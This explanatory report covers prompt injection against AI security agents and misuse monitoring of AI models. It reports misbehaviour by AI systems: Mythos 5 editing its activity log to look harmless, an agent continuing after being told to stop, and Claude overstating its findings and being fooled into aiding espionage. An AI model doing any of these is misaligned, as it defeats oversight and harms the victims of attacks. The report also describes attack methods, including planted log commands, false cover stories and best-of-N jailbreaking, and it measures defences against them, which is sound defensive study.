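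*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 43 real attacks in hidden text on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Many targeted agents that sort incoming bug reports, so the image library's volunteers are more likely targets than the bank. The researchers replayed the attacks against five models with simulated tools. The attacks failed against four but worked about one time in five against the other, a small, fast model. Projects tend to choose small models for jobs that run on every new report, so the cheapest agents may be the most exposed.

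These cases show that attackers are trying, but provide little evidence of how often they succeed against security teams. Successes are hard to count because a suppressed alert gives nobody a reason to investigate.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Most tests use fixed attacks, which researchers write in advance and don't revise when a model resists. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models tools for running commands and asked them to investigate problems recorded in cloud logs. The study ran each of 32 attacks five times and intercepted the commands before they could do harm. When the prompt allowed models to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86% of trials, GPT-4o in 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the planted text in 80% of trials but still ran the command in 9%. Even when the logs contained no attack, Llama ran dangerous commands in 44%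 of trials.

Planted text can mislead an AI model without giving it orders. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a false cover story to malware, presenting it as a legitimate security product. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 30 of 35 malicious programs benign, although direct orders had fooled it on none of them. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none benign, but they rated 71% and 43% of the programs, respectively, as something less than malicious. The study measured these lower ratings against Gemini's original verdicts, so the cover story may not explain all of them. Where it does, the lower rating could move the malware down an analyst's queue and delay its review.

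Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. In *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (2025), one misleading comment got malicious code past a reviewer running on GPT-4.1-mini 72% of the time, while another succeeded only 2% of the time. A test that used only the second comment would have made the reviewer look safe.

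An adaptive attacker keeps revising the text until it works. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in a separate paper also called *ALIBI*, found that such attackers could hide more than 90% of the flaws that each of four AI vulnerability detectors caught when not under attack. The detectors used small or older models, so current ones might do better. Tenet's attack was also adaptive, using an AI that learned from each refusal what wording the target would accept.

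The bank's attackers usually can't see how its agent responds, which makes it harder for them to adapt their attacks. But if the bank uses a widely sold product, an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it. Better models should help in either case. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark. That comparison with earlier models doesn't show how often attacks still succeed.

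### Marking and filtering the data

The simplest defence is to mark where the data begins and ends and tell the model that nothing inside is an instruction. This adds only a few words to the prompt and removes no evidence. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, it cut the success rate of false authority claims from 68% to 15%, but the attack that had spoiled 96% of summaries without it still spoiled 75%. When Choi and colleagues warned Gemini that attackers control the text inside a file, the number of malicious programs it classified as benign fell from 29 to 15 out of 35. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that such warnings gave little protection against adaptive attackers.

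A filter goes further by removing suspicious text before the model sees it. In Shah's study, Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same text outside a log. A stricter filter might catch more, but suspicious text is often evidence in security work, so removing it could hinder an investigation.

Filtering out hostile instructions can also remove information that an agent needs. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) measured this loss. One task was to list indicators of compromise, the addresses and other traces that defenders search for after an attack. With a filter designed for writing summaries, models found only 51% to 75% of the indicators. They found 94% to 98% when the system set possible indicators aside before filtering. On GitHub, removing hidden comments stopped every attack that *Who Is Prompt-Injecting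 Coding Agents?* replayed, but it also removed every legitimate hidden instruction.

In another task, models rated the severity of alerts whose evidence contained planted text. The table shows how often they got the rating wrong.

| Model | No defence | Filter only | Severity rules only | Filter and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53% | 73% | 17% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 34% | 50% | 14% | 11% |
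| Grok 4 Fast | 56% | 69% | 14% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 41% | 8% | 5% |

Filtering alone made every model worse, probably because it removed useful context along with the planted text. The severity rules run outside the model and override its rating when the evidence contains certain signs, such as abuse of a privileged account. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares wrote these rules by hand for the kinds of attack in the test, so the rules would probably help less against unfamiliar attacks. They can also lower a correct "critical" rating to "high".

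The planted text didn't cause all of these errors. Without defences, between 19% and 25% of cases went from a correct rating on clean evidence to a wrong one after the attack. By that measure, Claude and Qwen were about equally easy to mislead, even though Claude made twice as many errors overall.

### Separating reading from acting

Tenet's researchers say the danger arises when the same AI reads outside data and can act on it. The bank could therefore split its agent in two. The first component, which has no tools, reads the logs and fills in a short form with the alert number, the affected machine and a severity chosen from a fixed list. The second component can isolate laptops, and the form is its only input. If an attacker uses text planted in the logs to request a change to the bank's website settings, the first component cannot pass the request on because the form has no field for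 it.

The form also leaves out details that the second component might need, and an unusual attack may not fit it. The bank has to build and maintain two components instead of one. And the split doesn't prevent an attacker from suppressing an alert, since the attacker's sentence can still cause the first component to choose the wrong severity.

The split fails if the components exchange free text. In Tenet's third demonstration, an AI at the monitoring service Sentry read a planted report, adopted the fake repair it proposed, and passed that repair to a coding agent. The coding agent trusted the repair and ran the attacker's code.

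A simpler option is to tell an agent to report problems but not repair them. In Shah's study, this cut the rate at which seven of the eight models ran planted commands to below 2%, but Llama still ran them in 30% of trials. The models still had the tools and had only been told not to use them for repairs. Removing the tools would have stopped Llama too, but a person would then have had to carry out every repair.

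The bank could also keep a single agent and withdraw its riskier tools once it has read anything from outside the bank. This suits an office assistant that occasionally opens an outsider's email. A defensive agent reads attackers' text from the start, so it would spend nearly all its time without those tools.

Checking each action separately avoids some of this loss. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested two models that analyse unfamiliar programs. Planted text led them to propose an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, and in 15 when the system presented the text purely as data. A check outside the models, which did not let text from the program authorise the use of tools, refused all 15. It also allowed all 40 legitimate requests from analysts, so it did not reduce usefulness in this test. The check would be harder to use overnight at the bank, where the agent often acts without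 a new request from anyone.

### Checking against a second source

An agent with no dangerous tools can still reach a false conclusion, so the bank needs to check important conclusions against something the attacker didn't write. In the password example, the bank could keep its own list of approved tests and refuse to close an alert as a test unless that test is on the list. For malware that uses a known product's name, Choi and colleagues recommend checking the file's digital signature, which is much harder to fake than a name.

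The second source has to be independent. Santos-Grueiro fed models the output of three analysis tools, which can all display the same planted text. A rule that counted each tool's output as separate support accepted a false claim in all 32 cases. A stricter rule traced the outputs to their common origin and counted them once. It accepted none of the false claims and kept all 32 true ones.

Extra checks take up people's time. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) didn't test planted instructions, but it measured how much work a second check can create for analysts. Its system made agents challenge each proposed decision and required stronger evidence before dismissing an alert. The system missed 3.1% of attack-related alerts, while every other approach in the study missed at least 40.4%. It also sent 18.4% of the 1,247 alerts to human analysts, or about 230 over a four-day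 scenario. A bank with one engineer on call at night might reserve these checks for administrators' accounts and payment systems, and accept a greater risk that planted text will hide something less serious.

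## Recording and monitoring use

If planted text causes the bank's overnight agent to close a real alert, the bank may not find out for weeks. Its security team will then have to work out what the agent read, what it did and who approved it, which is possible only if the bank kept a good record. Providers also want records so they can catch people who misuse their models, including those who spread an attack over so many requests that no single request triggers a filter. The bank may be unwilling to let the provider keep any record of its agent's work, even if it keeps a full record itself.

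### What the bank should record

Suppose the agent asked to disable an administrator's account, the engineer on call agreed, and part of the payment system failed an hour later. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator needs at least these details:

| Detail | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The engineer who started the agent that evening | Who was responsible for it |
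| Agent and model version | The agent's own account, Claude Fable 5.2, version 12 of the bank's instructions | What made the decision |
| Scope | The rules in force that night | Whether the agent was allowed to act |
| Data read | Lines 4,100 to 4,350 of the login log | What the agent relied on, and whether an attacker wrote any of it |
| Commands run | The exact command sent to the account system | What the agent did, as opposed to what it reported |
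| Approvals | The engineer's approval at 02:21, with the evidence on the screen | What the engineer agreed to |
| Results | Account disabled at 02:22, two payment jobs failed at 03:15 | What changed and what to undo |

A bank should record which model answered each request, because it may not be the one the bank chose. Fable 5.2 passes the security requests it blocks to Claude Opus 4.8, so a bank that recorded only its chosen model could blame the wrong one for a bad decision. The bank should also keep a copy of the rules in force at the time, because someone may tighten them later.

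The data the agent read is the most awkward part of the record to keep. A full copy puts clients' names and addresses in a second place that the bank has to protect. A reference to line numbers in the original log avoids this, but it is useless if someone deletes the log, so the bank has to keep the log as long as it keeps the record.

The systems that carry out an agent's commands should write the log entries, because the agent may not report its own actions honestly. In AISI's August incident, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record, because the model can act on considerations it never writes down and give reasons that had little to do with what it did.

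### How a hash chain exposes edits

An intruder, or an employee with something to hide, might edit the record. A cryptographic hash function makes such edits easier to detect by turning any text into a short string, or fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find another text with the same fingerprint.

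In a hash chain, the bank calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint together. Here are three entries, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14 Agent read the login log | 0000 | 7c31 |
| 2 | 02:16 Agent isolated laptop 118 | 7c31 | e09b |
| 3 | 02:21 Engineer approved disabling the account | e09b | 52d4 |

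Laptop 118 was the wrong one, and someone later changes the number in entry 2 to 181 to hide the mistake. Anyone who recalculates that entry's fingerprint now gets a4f6, which doesn't match the stored e09b. The forger could also replace the stored fingerprint with a4f6, but entry 3 still contains e09b. Replacing it there too changes the fingerprint of entry 3 from 52d4 to 1b88.

A forger who controls the whole log can recompute every later fingerprint and leave a chain with no mismatches. The bank therefore needs to keep the latest fingerprint somewhere the forger can't reach, for example by sending it to an outside auditor every hour. The auditor holds only the fingerprint, 52d4, and learns nothing about the bank's clients. When the forged chain ends in 1b88 instead, the auditor knows that someone has changed the record, though not which entry or what it originally contained.

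A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the agent runs a command through a tool that keeps no log, the chain will be intact but won't include the command. The chain also can't reveal that an entry was false when the system wrote it. Someone could delete everything added since the auditor's last copy, and the remaining chain would still match that copy. The bank can catch some omissions by comparing the chain with records from other systems, such as the firewall's list of connections.

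Providers face the same problem when their own staff look at customers' data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* promises that a "tamper-proof" log records every time a reviewer opens a stored conversation, and that reviewers can neither change nor suppress the entries. A hash chain alone couldn't prevent reviewers from suppressing entries. The system would also have to block access to a conversation until it had written the entry.

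### Attacks that look harmless one request at a time

Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing them. Filters still check each request as it arrives, but they have no earlier requests to compare it with.

Reviewing each conversation separately can miss a pattern across several, according to Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Defenders ask all of these questions, but together they suggest that someone may be preparing a break-in. A penetration tester with a contract could also ask the same series.

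Checking requests one at a time also fails to detect repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Even if a filter has a 99% chance of blocking each version, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 300 versions has a 95% chance of at least one success. A system that counted the attempts and suspended the account after 20 would reduce that chance to 18%, unless the attacker had more accounts.

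An attacker can also divide the work among agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites Anthropic's September threat report, which describes an operation that targeted roughly 50 organisations. One agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A single session in such an operation might contain only a login or a file transfer.

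Even when a customer is honest, their agent can cause problems that are hard to detect from a single request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop. A system can recognise this only if it can compare the agent's later action with the earlier instruction.

### From stored activity to suspension

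Suppose a thief copies one of the bank's API keys and uses it to plan an attack on a hospital. Catching this requires a stored record of the activity. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days. These can include prompts, answers and the scores its classifiers gave them.

Software then looks for connections between requests, such as a shared key, internet address or target. The bank normally uses this key to review code during office hours. Over four nights, someone uses it to ask about the hospital's remote login system, its antivirus software and ways to copy a database without being noticed. Each request stays below the filter's threshold, but together they differ sharply from the bank's normal use, so the software flags them.

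Next, a person decides whether the flag is right. Misuse is rare, so even an accurate monitor may raise mostly false alarms, as the earlier calculation for single requests showed. For example, the bank might have a new night shift or be helping the hospital under contract. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations with its most capable models, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, such as after an automated flag.

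If a bank's key is correctly flagged as stolen, the provider can cancel that key or suspend the bank's whole account. Cancelling the key lets everyone else at the bank keep working, but the thief may have copied other keys. Suspending the account blocks those keys too, but it also disconnects the bank's overnight agent, possibly during the break-in that exposed the key.

Patient attackers can exploit the storage limit by spacing out their steps. An attack in five steps, two weeks apart, takes eight weeks, and no 30-day period contains more than three of the steps, so a rule that requires four connected steps would never flag it. The attacker takes a risk by waiting, since in eight weeks the hospital may fix the flaw or the bank may replace the key. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues for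 storing data for a "meaningful period of time" but not for 30 days specifically.

Keeping records for longer can be valuable. When Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests this summer, it eventually found an intrusion from January. If it had deleted those records after 30 days, it would not have found the intrusion. But the longer a provider keeps its customers' data, the more a thief or a court could obtain.

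### Anthropic's 30-day rule and the objections

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and required data from both to be kept for 30 days. The rule applies to models that Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes as a substantial step up in ability and likely to create elevated risk if misused. The list now includes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The rule also applies when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that flagged content can be kept for up to two years.

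The change affected businesses with zero data retention, which had to give it up to use the new models. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations. A company that lets another firm hold sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Many of Anthropic's customers also work under rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with retention. They accepted that a person should check flags but wanted their own staff to do it.

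Some organisations refused to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private test questions. Security teams have a similar worry, because their prompts may describe vulnerabilities they haven't fixed.

Courts can also demand stored data. Last year, in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

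In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the data retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which leaves the stored data with the customer. Until EFS is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

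For those customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up much of the detection it had called essential a few weeks earlier. Its filters still check every request, and it can withdraw the arrangement after misuse. The offer covers only the Fable models, so organisations vetted for Mythos, which has fewer cyber safeguards, remain under the 30-day rule. This seems sensible because undetected misuse of Mythos could do more harm.

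### Who holds the data, keys and flags

In August, OpenAI previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it presented as a way to keep offering zero data retention. Zero data retention was never OpenAI's default for businesses. Software customers need its approval, and those without it are subject to the ordinary 30-day logs. PSP doesn't cover consumer subscriptions.

Eight members of an American financial security group, which includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped Anthropic design EFS. They wanted to know who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated review could access, and when a person might look at the data. The table compares the arrangements on similar points.

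| Arrangement | Data | Keys | Detection | Flags | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their own platforms | The provider's side, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Anthropic | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | Since 9 June |
| EFS | Customer, in its own cloud account | Customer | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on platforms they manage | Customer | Public beta since November |
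| PSP with customer storage | Customer | Customer | OpenAI | Customer gets the full alert, OpenAI gets its type and severity | Yes, for approved customers |
| PSP with OpenAI storage | OpenAI | Customer, under the August plan | OpenAI | Customer gets the full alert, OpenAI gets its type and severity | Yes, for particular customers |

According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by the AI consultancy Convective, OpenAI began rolling out PSP on 22 September. EFS doesn't yet work on Microsoft's platform. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud companies for the storage. Customers can also turn on its parts separately, so the table shows EFS with all of them on.

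When the EFS monitor finds something, it creates a Safety Case, which the bank can send to the system that collects its other alerts. Pogorelec reports that these cases contain no prompts or answers. That keeps client data out of the alert system, but an analyst who wants to know what happened has to look up the conversations in the bank's own storage.

OpenAI's November terms for its own storage differ somewhat from its August plan. The plan said that only the customer would control the keys, while the terms say that the logs are encrypted and that nobody will read them unless the law requires it. If only the customer had the keys, OpenAI would need the customer's help to comply with such a requirement. For one way of calling the models, the terms also say that OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests. A monitor that works from such a sample could miss a slow attack,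 because the sample might leave out some of the attack's harmless-looking steps.

Holding the encryption keys protects a customer if somebody steals the stored files, but not if a monitoring program copies more than it should. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that data employees can't see may still be accessible to the AI company's software, which has to decrypt the text to scan it.

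A customer could get some assurance by checking the program itself. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses two techniques that help with this. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't inspect. Remote attestation gives the customer evidence of which program is running there, so the customer can release its keys only to that program. Tetali lists software updates as an unsolved problem. A provider has to change its monitor as attackers change their methods, and the customer then has to check each new version or take it on trust.

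Neither system replaces the bank's own record of its agent. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that PSP detects abuse but does not give the customer a forensic record, and that under zero data retention the work of investigation still has to be done elsewhere. In August, Gogia contrasted OpenAI, which wanted customers to hold the evidence, with Anthropic, which wanted enough content to investigate itself. That contrast has partly reversed since EFS. Both companies now offer to leave the evidence with the customer, but only OpenAI has said it will receive a signal about each flag.

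### When a thief uses the customer's account

Anthropic says it has seen attackers use stolen enterprise credentials, and that these cases are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. Each design would respond differently to the thief with the bank's API key.

Under 30-day retention, an Anthropic reviewer could read the conversations and see that they concern a hospital, but wouldn't know whether the bank had agreed to test the hospital's defences and would have to ask. Under EFS, the flag goes to the bank, which knows who should have the key and whether anyone there is working for a hospital. The bank can cancel the key within minutes, and has a strong reason to do so because it is also a victim of the theft.

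Someone has to read each flag, and Help Net Security notes that under EFS the customer has to staff the alert queue. A large bank already has people for this, but a small company may have nobody at work over the weekend. The attack could continue until Monday unless one of Anthropic's filters happened to block the thief's requests.

PSP might do better in that case, because OpenAI also receives the type and severity of the alert and can act on them. That information is less useful if the bank has Daybreak Red. The normal work of the bank's penetration testers would then trigger severe alerts about exploit development, and OpenAI couldn't read the conversations to distinguish the testers from the thief. It would have to either risk interrupting legitimate work or wait for the bank to respond.

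If the customer stores the data and the thief also gets into the bank's cloud account, he may be able to delete the conversations and any Safety Cases nobody has read. The bank should keep the monitoring data in a separate account with different administrators. An auditor who regularly received fingerprints of the data could at least tell if someone had changed it.

A thief might also hold keys from five companies and do a fifth of the work with each. A provider that stored all five companies' logs could compare them. If each company stored its own logs, the monitor would have to work across five separately encrypted stores or keep some information of its own about each company's activity. Gogia similarly points out that detection over time requires the system to retain some information.

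### When the customer is the attacker

Thirty-day retention is most effective when the customer is a security consultancy that passed the provider's vetting but breaks into companies that never hired it. The provider holds the evidence, and its reviewers can read flagged conversations and suspend the account without warning the consultancy.

EFS sends the flag to the consultancy, which has no reason to report itself. The consultancy also learns from the flag that the monitor has detected something. It could keep changing the wording or timing of its requests until the flags stop, much as adaptive attackers revise planted text. Anthropic can still act on what its filters detect in single requests, but its announcement mentions no way for a flag about a pattern of requests to reach anyone other than the customer.

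Under PSP, the consultancy would get the full alert too, but OpenAI would know the type and severity and could suspend the account. The consultancy could then appeal, but it would choose what to share with OpenAI, so it could send a few innocent conversations and leave out the rest. OpenAI should treat a refusal to share relevant material as a reason to keep the account suspended.

OpenAI also has a power it calls Safety Retention. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for certain models, keep the content its classifiers flag, and have people read it. It must first notify the customer in writing, and a guilty consultancy would probably stop using the models once notified. That would protect its next victims but produce little evidence about earlier ones, because the old conversations would still be in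 the consultancy's own storage.

PSP therefore seems better than EFS at dealing with an abusive customer, though worse than ordinary retention. The difference matters less while both companies limit these arrangements to organisations they have approved, because an organisation such as a large bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals.

A bank's security staff are the people most likely to have access to the least restricted models, and they would also normally receive the alerts about misuse. An engineer who misused a model could therefore be the one who closed the alert about it. The bank should send a copy of each alert to somebody who doesn't use the models for security work, such as its internal auditors.

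### Missing error rates

Neither Anthropic's announcement of EFS nor OpenAI's preview of PSP gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so a bank can't tell how many attacks the monitors would miss or how many analysts it would need to handle the flags. As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or specific criteria for what counts as a cyberattack.

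Outside scrutiny has since begun at OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published in November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors could measure PSP's error rates if they are allowed to test it.

Anthropic's first search missed the January intrusion, even though customer confidentiality was not an obstacle. This is weak evidence that a monitor can miss serious cases, and one miss is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

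A provider could measure detection by hiring testers to spread staged attacks over several accounts, then counting how many the monitor detected and how long each detection took. Measuring false alarms under EFS would be harder because the customer decides whether each flag was right, so Anthropic would have to ask for the results. Anthropic has also promised not to train its classifiers on this data, so even flags that customers reported as wrong would be of limited use in improving the monitor.

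## How defensive tools reach attackers

The thief with the bank's API key is an invented example, but real thieves have run attacks on stolen keys for weeks at a time. An attacker can get AI meant for defenders by stealing an account, breaking into a supplier, posing as a defender, or abusing approved access. An attacker can also copy the capability or replace it with something the provider doesn't control, such as a model that anyone can download. A safeguard against one of these methods often does nothing against the others.

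### Operators who said they were testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that was using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told the model it was helping with defensive testing. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

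Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. At one technology company, Claude took data from internal databases and sorted it by intelligence value. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic didn't name the victims, and the public can't check its estimate of Claude's share of the work.

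Claude's training failed here because the model acted on a claim it could not verify. Filters on single requests had little to detect, since each one resembled ordinary security work. Anthropic noticed the operation because it went on for so long, and by then the group had already broken into some of its targets. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. Identity checks would have made the pretence harder, though not impossible for a state.

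Attackers can also pose as defenders to their victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The attacker claimed that two of the companies it had broken into and extorted had also paid it rewards for reporting flaws, known as bug bounties, of $2,000 and $5,000. If the claim is true, a record of accepted bug reports does not rule out that someone is a criminal.

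### Stolen keys and a compromised supplier

Other suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and compromised a French retail chain. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen AI keys. The hacktivist worked alone and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined the stolen data with older leaks and published a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

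Some owners had left their keys in software they published. The hacktivist spread requests across several keys to blend in with the owners' normal use. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key or use it for computing at the owner's expense, and that the key also provides cover because the activity appears under the owner's name. Anthropic eventually disrupted both operations, but three weeks is more time than a thief needs to break into a company, which can take only hours.

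An AI vendor can hold keys to several companies' models. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in one vendor's automated test system that caused it to expose the vendor's keys to models from multiple providers. The criminal used the keys to continue attacking the vendor and others, and tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal's goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but more than a dozen approaches all failed. According to Anthropic, the stolen keys came from customers' systems, and Anthropic's own systems were never compromised.

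### The April breach of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, had gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. They had been using it since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) says they apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. An employee of an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the guess drew on information hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

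Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. Its statement doesn't cover how the group got in, how long it had access or what it did with the model.

If the reporting is right, Anthropic relied on the supplier's controls, and they failed. A hard-to-guess address is not enough protection, so the supplier's environment also needed to check who was using the model. The safeguards that OpenAI later required for GPT-6 Cyber, such as accepting requests only from approved internet addresses, would make a repeat harder, but they would not stop a contractor from letting friends work through an approved computer.

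The reports mention no cyberattacks by the group, which reportedly said it was curious. The harm shown is therefore loss of control over the model, though attackers could have exploited the same gap. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A small risk per person does add up. If 5,000 people have access and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 39%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. The breach shows that this was possible but isn't evidence that it happened.

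### Approved users who abuse their access

Of these cases, the April breach comes closest to abuse by an approved user because of the contractor's reported role. The reports don't establish whether this person had permission to use Mythos or only worked for a company that did. Either way, a background check would not have helped much, because the person was who they said they were. That left the employer's supervision of its staff and Anthropic's monitoring as safeguards, and the group reportedly still had access two weeks later.

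The lack of a clearer case is only weak evidence that such abuse is rare. Penetration testers' normal requests look like attacks, and some monitoring arrangements send alerts to the customer, whose own employee may be responsible. An abuser could also take what a model finds and use it elsewhere, where the provider would never see it.

A background in security doesn't show that a person will use their skills for defence. Anthropic identified two of the operators behind an operation against roughly fifty organisations as undergraduates at a Chinese university. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. Their group took student data from an education company and also found previously unknown flaws in a major security product by testing it in a lab. Defenders do the same kind of testing, but the group kept its exploits instead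 of reporting the flaws. These operators weren't vetted customers, but work experience like the intern's would help anyone applying for trusted access.

### Testing tools that anyone can download

An attacker who can't get a restricted product may be able to assemble something similar from free tools. The spies in the 2025 operation relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote little malware of their own. Their main contribution was the software that let Claude operate these tools together.

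Attackers now have less need to write their own software for coordinating AI agents. PentAGI, a free program for penetration testing, does much of the same work. Anthropic found that both the hacktivist and the criminal who attacked AI vendors had used public programs of this kind. The criminal kept a scope file for each target, as a professional tester would. The software could follow the file but couldn't verify that the target's owner had agreed to that scope.

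Developers run a scanner called TruffleHog on their own code to find forgotten passwords and keys. Another French-speaking criminal ran it on 1.8 million Android apps. Most of the confirmed break-ins linked to that person started from this scan or a similar search of GitHub.

The vetting described earlier doesn't cover these tools, because anyone can download them without applying. Withdrawing them would hurt honest testers and small companies, while criminals would keep their copies. A model provider still has some control over tools that depend on its model, because it can filter requests and ban accounts. It loses that control when the attacker uses an open-weight model instead.

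### Open-weight models and distillation

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, watch how people use them or ban anyone. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company published the weights. CAISI (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks.

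K3 was well behind the best closed models. On AISI's older simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. On 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, K3 never built an exploit that could run an attacker's code, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, appeared in October and was much closer to the leading models.

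Distillation may be helping open-weight developers catch up. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of using fake accounts and stolen credentials to distill Claude. It attributes to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026.

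Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, appears to have targeted security skills in particular. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Strict filters can therefore slow copying as well as attacks, but filters on security topics can't stop copying entirely. Anthropic's research found that distilled models can help people reach dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied answers they were trained on contain little about security.

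The accusations have official support. CyberScoop reports that in September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies, including Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), and called distillation the core of their AI development strategy. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, according to TechRadar. Anthropic competes with these companies. It can count the exchanges but can't easily measure how much they improved the resulting models, and Zhipu might have reached nearly the same ability without them.

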